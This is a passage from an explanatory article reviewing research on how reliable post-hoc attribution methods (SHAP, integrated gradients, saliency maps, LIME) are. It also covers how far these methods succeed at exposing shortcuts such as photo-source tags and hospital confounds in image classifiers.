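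It also requires the class of models to contain every function made by joining the chosen local behaviour to straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

By the theorem, someone who knows only the scores, and that they came from a large neural network, can't rule out a model that would make their inference wrong. The inference may still be right for the particular network they are studying. A lender who knew that nobody's approval probability dips between $20,000 and $40,000 could infer much more from a score of 0. The scores also still correctly divide the difference from the baseline, which is what they were defined to do.

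Scores can mislead even when the model has an ordinary shape. For example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x* at *x* = 1, with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. The output is 0 at the input and averages 0.6 over the baseline, so the score is −0.6. But the slope at 1 is +1, so raising *x* raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the coefficient of *x*² is drawn from a standard normal distribution, then for baselines like this one the score and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

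### Experiments on trained networks

Ordinary training might rarely produce models like those in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables of data (including credit approvals and the origins of wines) and three collections of small images. For individual features, they asked whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output varies with the feature more than it does in 80% of comparable cases. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 copies of each input in which the feature was shifted by up to 10% of its range.

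SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every comparison. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because both questions concern small changes and these methods measure the model's behaviour close to the input. For small enough changes, the gradient provably gives the right answer. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

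The results on tabular data are more informative than the image results, because they show that the failure described by the theorem also occurs in networks that nobody chose for their difficulty. The image results are harder to interpret because the researchers tested single pixels, while people who look at a saliency map usually want to know about a region, such as the snow behind a wolf. The SHAP software also scored images by covering groups of pixels, so its scores measured the effect of groups rather than single pixels.

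### Asking the model directly

The researchers got their true answers by running the network on altered inputs, and they recommend that users do the same. They prove how many runs a user needs to tell whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. The user tries *n* random values in that range and concludes that the feature matters if the output ever changes. If the model ignores the feature, the output never changes, so there are no false alarms.

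The chance of catching a real effect depends on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature. If it has changed by ε at some point, it must still differ from the original output for a distance of ε ÷ *L* on either side. A random value lands in that stretch with probability 2ε ÷ (*L*δ), or less if the stretch runs over the edge of the range, so

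sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, changes of up to 5% in the feature and an effect of 1% on the output, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five runs reveal it more than 90% of the time. But if ten features may affect the output only in combination, the user must vary all ten together, and the chance per run falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly 20,000 runs. Twenty features would take about 200 million. They also prove that no general-purpose strategy for choosing the runs could do much better in the worst case.

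A limit on steepness would not make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable, because the proof of the main theorem still works with one. The advantage of the other approach is that it runs the model on the inputs that the question is about. It needs few runs for a single change, such as clearing a missed payment, but many when the question covers many features at once. Users of a large network also may not know *L*, and then they can't calculate how many runs are enough.

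### Why simple models escape

If the lender's model is linear, the score of feature *j* is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline, *wⱼ*(*xⱼ* − *bⱼ*). A user who divides the score by that distance gets the weight, which gives the effect of any change in the feature. The theorem doesn't apply because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its behaviour near the input can't vary independently of its behaviour elsewhere.

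Additive models with flexible curves also have this problem, since all four income models in the table are of that kind. But the user can get around it by collecting scores for many applicants and plotting them against income. The plot matches the model's income curve exactly, apart from a constant.

Attribution scores become less faithful as models become more complicated, according to computer scientist Jessica Hullman's report on a talk by the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg. An extended version of Shapley values adds terms for pairs of features, then for triples, and so on. It recovers a model faithfully if it includes terms for combinations as large as any the model uses. A deep network may use combinations of any size, and 30 features already have more than a billion combinations. Ordinary SHAP averages over all of them to produce 30 scores, one for each feature. In von Luxburg's view,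 the guarantees of faithfulness therefore hold for simple models, which hardly need explaining.

### Credit for irrelevant features

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, two researchers in Toulouse, criticise Shapley values on different grounds. They work with models small enough for a reader to check every possible input, and show that a feature can get a high score when it has no bearing on the output. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, they imagine a college that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up:

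- Honours students: 1.
- Other arts students: 7 if they come from a city, 4 if they don't.
- Everyone else: 0.

The student has honours status, lives in a city and studies science. The prediction is 1 because of her honours status, and it would still be 1 if her home, her subject or both were different.

To compute a student's Shapley values, we average the model's prediction over all students who share whichever of her facts are treated as "present". Every combination of honours status, home and subject (science, arts or humanities) gets equal weight.

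| Facts present | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| City | 5/3 |
| Science | 1/2 |
| City and science | 1/2 |
| Honours, with or without the others | 1 |

The three facts can be added in six orders. In two of them, honours comes first and changes the average from 17/12 to 1, a contribution of −5/12. In one, it comes after city alone and contributes −2/3. In the other three, it comes after science, with or without city, and contributes +1/2 each time. These six contributions add up to zero, so honours gets a score of 0 even though it is the only fact that matters. The two facts that don't matter, city and science, get scores of 1/12 and −1/2.

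If the college predicts 3 and 2 activities for the arts students instead of 7 and 4, the scores become 5/18 for honours, 1/36 for city and −2/9 for science. Honours now ranks as the most important feature, although the model treats every honours student as before.

The scores in this example are wrong partly because the method treats the predicted class as a quantity. One could instead apply Shapley values to an output that is 1 if the model predicts one activity and 0 if it predicts any other. That output depends only on honours status, so the method correctly gives honours 1/2 and the other facts 0.

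This repair doesn't help when the output is already yes or no. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an earlier example, a model with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. If all four features are 0, the output is 0. Changing the first feature leaves it at 0, and changing any one of the others turns it to 1. Yet the first feature has a Shapley value of 0.172, larger in size than the −0.120 for each of the others. The positive score correctly reflects that having 0 for the first feature makes an output of 1 more likely on average, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know what this output depends on.

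Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four such features, leaving out the two that never vary. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, and the problem occurred in 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in about 0.2% of pairs. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same two researchers, also found misleading scores on several small benchmark datasets, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs larger classifiers with the same fault. These results show that the problem exists, but they give little idea of how often it affects a deployed model.

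The zero score for honours is the most worrying case, because people do read zeros as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. But a value near zero can also come from large effects that cancel out, as they did for the honours student.

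### Logic-based explanations

Marques-Silva and Huang would replace scores with sets of features that guarantee the output. An abductive explanation is a set of features that is sufficient and minimal. It is sufficient if holding those features at their current values keeps the output the same whatever the other features are, and minimal if no feature can be dropped from the set. In symbols, a set *S* is sufficient for the output at *v* if

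*f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every input *x* with *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *S*.

For the student, the only such set contains just honours. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values one could change to get a different output. Both kinds of explanation distinguish between the two lending models, which Shapley values could not do.

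| Model, for an applicant with both problems | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AND | missed payment and open applications together | missed payment; open applications |
| OR | missed payment; open applications | missed payment and open applications together |

An applicant can read in the last column which problems to fix.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation because it covers every possible input. With a complete table of inputs and outputs, search time grows moderately with the size of the table, but the table has 16 rows for four yes-or-no features and more than a billion for 30. For larger models, researchers translate the question into logical or numerical constraints and give it to an automated solver. Some families of models have fast special-purpose algorithms. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that computational complexity remains a drawback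 of the approach.

Because the method covers every input, it also covers impossible ones. If a model would change its output for an applicant aged 20 with 30 years of employment, a sufficient set must rule out that applicant, even though no such person exists. The explanation may then include features that make no difference among real applicants. The method also classifies each feature only as relevant or irrelevant, so it does not show how much a feature matters.

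### Scrambling the network

Researchers can also test an attribution method experimentally, by damaging a network and checking whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. Randomizing all the weights erases what the network learned, so if its saliency map for a photograph still looks the same, the map can't have depended on that learning.

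Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. This method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, and produces sharp, attractive pictures. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network.

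With integrated gradients, the bird in a photograph was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomized several groups of layers. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the outline of the image shows through whatever the gradients are. A person looking at the map could easily miss that the network no longer worked.

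In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later researchers accepted the principle behind the tests but disputed what a failure proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network probably will too. The two maps can therefore match even if the method is sensitive to the network.

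They designed tasks without this ambiguity. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as plain gradients did. The evidence is mostly example maps that the researchers judged by eye, which is a weakness because Adebayo and colleagues had found that visual inspection can be misleading. But the espresso example shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

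Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One is that the test favors noisy methods. A method passes if its maps before and after scrambling are dissimilar, and two maps of random dots are about as dissimilar as the usual measure allows. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may partly explain why they did so well.

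The other objection is that scrambling a network's upper layers leaves its lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the output can't depend on that patch, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after the scrambling, so the two maps should be somewhat alike. Some networks also have connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of one such network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

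Another test compared the methods by replacing patches of each image with blurred copies and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the scrambling test. Blurred patches are unlike ordinary photographs, so this ranking isn't decisive either.

The scrambling test is still in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. It works best for detecting methods that ignore the network completely. If scrambling every layer leaves a map unchanged on a task where the right map should change, the method is useless for debugging. Smaller differences in how much the maps change are a poor basis for ranking methods.

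### Advice for similar people

Many researchers want explanations to be robust, so that two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. Applicants mostly want recourse, a change within their power that would improve the outcome. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for almost any definition of a good enough improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both be robust and provide recourse.

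The attribution method has to meet only two modest requirements. Its scores must vary continuously with the input, and whenever a person can make a change that would help enough, the scores must point in the direction of such a change.

The model *f*(*x*) = *x*² shows why this is impossible. Suppose a person can change *x* by at most 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. If *x* is below −0.75, they can succeed only by lowering it, and if *x* is above 0.75, only by raising it. In between, either direction works. For its sign to give the right direction, the score must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so if it has no jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point who followed the score would leave *x* unchanged, although moving in either direction would work.

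Van Erven had run into a version of this problem when he tried and failed to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. The researchers modelled a website that rejects a photograph if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. If the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker fixes the picture. The researchers tried LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on such a picture, and none identified a change that would help.

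Fokkema and colleagues' theorem applies to every attribution method, but it concerns particular models and the places where the best advice switches direction, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies at any input but only to complete and linear methods. If they had to choose, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, which is sensible when the explanation is meant to help an applicant. A jump in the explanation needn't be an error about the model, because two people on either side of a switching point may correctly receive opposite advice.

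One way to avoid the conflict is to offer several options instead of a single list of scores. For example, the website could tell users that either a lighter or a darker background would work. The conflict also disappears for some simple models. If a classifier is linear and people want the favourable class, the shortest route to that class changes smoothly from one person to the next.

Developers can also build models that mislead attribution methods. Von Luxburg warned that even with an ordinary model, a company that does not want to reveal its reasons can choose among methods that give very different explanations of the same decision.

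## Do explanations expose shortcuts that nobody was looking for?

An explanation can describe a model inaccurately and still help its developers find a shortcut, provided they check what it suggests by other means. Some of the best evidence for post-hoc methods comes from researchers who noticed something unexpected in heat maps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution score.

### The horse tag

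Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small local patterns in each region of a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. They were almost equally good at ranking horse pictures above others, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

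The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output and shares it out backwards through the computation until it reaches the pixels. At each step, unit *i* receives the score

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ [ *zᵢⱼ* ÷ Σₖ *zₖⱼ* ] × *Rⱼ*,

where *Rⱼ* is the score of a later unit *j*, and *zᵢⱼ* is the amount that unit *i* contributed to the value of *j*. The pixel scores add up to the output.

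The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's highest scores fell in the lower left corner, on a line of text giving the photograph's source. The researchers then checked the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed them in almost a decade of use. The researchers compare the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

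The researchers used the heat map to choose what to edit. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". Because these edits changed only the tag, they show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it.

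### Sorting the heat maps automatically

Few people will look through thousands of heat maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar ones. It shrinks every map for a category to a small grid and links two maps if either is among the other's nearest neighbours. Let *W* be the table of links (1 for linked, 0 for not linked) and *D* a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The program then computes the eigenvalues of

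*L* = *D* − *W*.

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the program looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (The researchers used a rescaled version of *L* so that they could compare categories of different sizes.)

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and show-jumping hurdles. Grouping the pictures themselves did not separate the tagged ones.

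The researchers already knew about the tag when they ran this analysis, so SpRAy's finding about the neural network was more impressive. The network accepts only square pictures, and the team had filled out rectangular ones by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue bands above and below the photograph. SpRAy isolated a group of aeroplane pictures whose heat maps were strongest on those bands. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye earlier.

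They tested this suspicion too. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" more than any other way of making the picture square. Bands of a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score on pictures of other things.

SpRAy only picks out which pictures to look at, and a person still has to work out what they have in common. It also compares heat maps by position, so it would probably be less likely to find a tag that appeared in a different place each time.

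### X-rays from different hospitals

People have found shortcuts in medical models mostly by testing them on other data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained a network on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images and used AUC to measure how well it ranked new images.

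| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined test set. Knowing the hospital helps there, but it doesn't help rank two patients from the same hospital, which would explain why the network did so much worse on each hospital separately. The Indiana figure is less certain, because that set included only 39 pneumonia cases and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

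Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. This proves that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network relied on it. A further experiment came closer to showing that. The researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

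Explanations played little part in this. Zech and colleagues made coarse heat maps only for the network that identified the hospital, so the maps could not show which features the pneumonia network used.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. Explanations were central to their study. According to the summary in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, they combined explanation methods with generative adversarial networks, which can produce artificial images.

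The networks also failed on images from new hospitals. Such a failure shows that the network used something that does not work at those hospitals, and the explanations suggested what it was. DeGrave and colleagues argue that developers need both explanations and tests at new hospitals, since a network may do well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. For example, if two hospitals put the same mark on X-rays of their sickest patients, testing at the second hospital would not reveal that the network uses the mark.

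Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses detectors built for particular shortcuts, such as image sharpness and contrast, so it can find only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. If a detector can separate the COVID-positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, a model could too. The detectors found both of these shortcuts in a popular public dataset and neither in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

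### The husky experiment

The paper that introduced LIME includes a small test of whether explanations help people notice a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky".

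The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the shortcut was easy to spot. Snow is easy to see and covers much of the picture, and the two mistakes were strong clues, since nearly half of the students had suspected the background without any explanation. Also, no group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may be due to the second look.

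### A planted signal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for reading X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They trained models on hand X-rays (to estimate the age of a child's bones), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. To make the models rely on a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a slight background blur to the training images for one class, such as "pre-puberty".

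They then measured whether each model relied on the signal. For a signal planted in class *j*, the "spurious score" is

P( *f*(*x* with the signal added) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ).

To compute this score, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to a class other than *j*, added the signal, and measured the share that switched to class *j*. They called a model "spurious" if the score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and every signal. Unlike most studies of explanations, the test therefore used an intervention to establish whether a model relied on a signal.

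The researchers tried three types of explanation. One was attribution, using gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

Another was concept activation, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. To test the tag, a user collects images that contain it, records a layer's internal values for each one, and fits a linear classifier that separates these values from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction *v* that stands for "tag". For an image with internal values *a*, the sensitivity of class *k* to the tag is

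∇*hₖ*(*a*) · *v*,

where *hₖ* is the score for the class as a function of those values. If the result is positive, a small move towards "tag" raises the score. Adebayo and colleagues also tested six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect.

The remaining type, training-point ranking, lists the training examples that most affected the model's output for a given image. Its usual tool, the influence function, estimates how the loss on a test image *t* would change if training example *i* counted for slightly more:

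influence = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*i*).

Each ∇*L* shows how the loss on an example changes with the model's parameters, and *H* is the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how the other examples would limit how far the parameters move. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The simpler model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the rankings partly reflect the simpler model rather than the network.

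### Known and unknown signals

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution heat maps using a measure of visual similarity. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table's scores are for hand X-rays, and its "ideal map" highlights only the planted signal.

| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
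|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious model on blurred images, and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

When an image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it if the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it if the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, a normal model's gradient map was even closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the gradient map of a model that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map but also gave many false alarms, which might be expected because its maps barely changed when researchers scrambled the network.

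None of the attribution methods showed that a model relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. A blurred background has no outline for a heat map to highlight, and it covers a large area.

The comparison on untagged images represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees no image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. Their evidence is less clear than they suggest, because the two models' maps did differ, with a similarity of 0.37, which is weak on their own scale. To alert the user, the difference would have to be larger than the difference between two normal models, and someone would have to be able to tell from it that something was wrong.

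This is also a particularly hard version of the problem. A fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC carried the tag, so anyone who examined enough of the heat maps was bound to see some with the tag highlighted. An engineer will often have the same chance to notice a shortcut if the test images come from the same source as the training data, but not if they come from elsewhere.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than attribution, but it missed the blur. When they tested only for the six parts of the hand, the results for a model that relied on the tag looked like those for a normal model. The researchers also tried a program that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of examples.

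Training-point ranking worked for all three signals, including the blur, if the user chose a test image that contained the signal. More of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. But the rankings could be falsely reassuring. A common check is whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, and the spurious models did better on this check than normal ones.

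### What users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

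| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the spurious models only when they had received a warning and were shown concept activation explanations. People who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the spurious models somewhat lower than people who saw no explanation, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But a rating of 3 would probably not stop a hospital from installing a model.

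The results differ from those of the husky experiment partly because Ribeiro and colleagues' students saw two revealing mistakes and a shortcut that filled the background. Participants in both studies spent a short time on an unfamiliar model, whereas the team that found the horse tag knew its classifiers well and could edit a picture as soon as something looked odd.

### Information that people cannot see

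Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if users don't notice it. They replaced the human user with a classifier that had to decide from an explanation whether the model relied on a planted signal.

For each signal, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using explanations of 140 of these models, and tested it on explanations of the other 60. The classifier's accuracy in this test is the "explainer divergence score". If the explanations contain no relevant information, the classifier can only guess and will be right half the time.

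A signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise) was planted in two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, and the heat maps were made with integrated gradients. The most interesting results are for images that did not contain the signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it.

| Images and planted signal | Heat maps | Training-point ranking | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 59% | 86% | 58% |
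| Flat shapes, stripe | 69% | 83% | 60% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 61% | 71% | 65% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 62% | 56% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 100% | 84% | 64% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98% | 65% | 57% |

The classifier was almost always right on the 3D shapes, although the heat maps showed nothing a person would recognise as a sign of a shortcut.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier study's measures. An "explainer" that produced only random noise scored 0.996 on the measure that compares spurious and normal models on ordinary images, about the same as an ideal explainer (0.991). Their own classifier was right 51% of the time with the random explainer and 82% with the ideal one.

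The signal that Cardozo and colleagues describe as unknown was unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same signal it later had to detect, each labeled with the correct answer. An engineer who has one model and suspects no particular shortcut has no such examples, and an engineer who could make them would already know what to test. The classifier may also have detected side effects of training on altered images rather than reliance on the signal. The experiment does show that explanations of ordinary images can carry a trace of a shortcut. To warn a user, a detector would have to work on shortcuts that were absent from its training, and Cardozo and colleagues did not test that.

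### An interpretable classifier on the same task

If post-hoc explanations are unreliable at this task, Rudin's argument suggests that a model designed to be readable should do better. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) compared the two approaches on chest X-rays. The models were trained to detect an enlarged heart, and the researchers planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area) in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The test images contained the shortcut at the same rate, so accuracy rose as the shortcut became more reliable.

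They applied five post-hoc methods to a standard network: LIME, SHAP, guided backpropagation, GradCAM, and a method that generates a version of the image belonging to the opposite class. They compared these with Attri-Net, an interpretable classifier that produces a map of the evidence for each disease and then uses logistic regression to make its prediction from the map. The two classifiers were about equally accurate.

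The main measure was the share of the planted pixels that fell among the top 10% of scores. The researchers calculated it only for images where adding the signal changed the prediction, which guaranteed that the model relied on the signal. They also checked whether adding the signal changed the map.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but struggled with the thin lines, probably because it scores whole patches and a patch can cover a small tag completely. In the researchers' examples, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way people could understand. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the model relied on the signal.

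SHAP's success doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which allows scores to be right about a particular network. The support for interpretable models is also modest. Attri-Net was the only one in the study, because the researchers dropped another that needed lengthy tuning. A neural network produces Attri-Net's maps, so only the final step is as readable as a scoring system. The researchers also knew where each signal was when they scored the maps. They did not test whether a radiologist who didn't know about the signal would notice it, and they call for experiments with people.

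### Explanatory inversion

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "explanatory inversion" for explanations that work backwards from the output instead of describing how the input led to it. A method that produces such explanations might raise a false alarm by crediting a feature merely because it correlates with the output.

To test whether explanations highlight features a model never learned to use, researchers add a new signal after training. In one experiment, a network learns to classify shapes in ordinary images. The researchers then put a bright pixel in the top left corner of every test image from one class. The network never had a chance to learn the connection between the pixel and the class, so in their view a good explanation should ignore the pixel. LIME, SHAP and other common methods often marked it as important.

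An unfamiliar bright pixel might still affect the output, as a grey square can. If it does, a method that highlights the pixel is correct. To find out, one would need to remove the pixel and rerun the network.

Tan and colleagues' score for inversion has a more basic problem. It combines *F*, a measure of how well an explanation matches the effects of changing features, with *R*, the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when that feature varies:

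inversion score = √[ (*R*² + (1 − *F*)²) ÷ 2 ].

A correct explanation can have a high *R*, which is supposed to mean that the explanation depends too much on the output. In a linear model where each unit of income adds 2 to the output, SHAP's score for income also rises by 2 per unit, which is exactly right. But *R* is then 1, and the inversion score is at least 0.71 on a scale where 0 is ideal.

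As a remedy, they also propose varying each feature slightly without changing the prediction, then lowering the attribution of features whose scores change a lot. This reduced inversion by 1.8% on average on their artificial data. Inversion is a real worry, but these experiments don't establish how common it is.

### From a hint to a test

The successful finds suggest how to use explanations without relying on them too much. A developer who wants to check a classifier could proceed as follows:

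1. Make heat maps for many inputs in every class, including small subgroups, and group similar maps.
2. Turn anything odd into a feature that one can change, such as "text in the lower left corner".
3. Remove the feature from inputs that have it, add it to inputs that don't, and count how many outputs change.
4. Repeat the edits with a neutral substitute, such as a grey patch of the same size in the same place.
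5. Measure accuracy on data in which the feature no longer goes with the label.

Suppose a developer adds the horse tag to 200 pictures without horses, and the classifier then labels 180 of them "horse". If a grey patch of the same size changes the label of only 4 pictures, the tag itself is responsible. If the patch changes 150 labels, the classifier is probably reacting to any unusual object in that corner, which is a different fault.

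Adding the feature is as important as removing it. A classifier might output "horse" if a picture contains either a tag or a hurdle. Removing the tag from a picture that contains both would not change the output, just as fixing one problem did not help the applicant under the OR model. Adding the tag to a picture with neither would reveal the shortcut.

Edits show that the model relies on the feature, and the last step shows how much that reliance affects accuracy. Zech and colleagues' comparison within each hospital is an easier version of that last step because it needs no new images.

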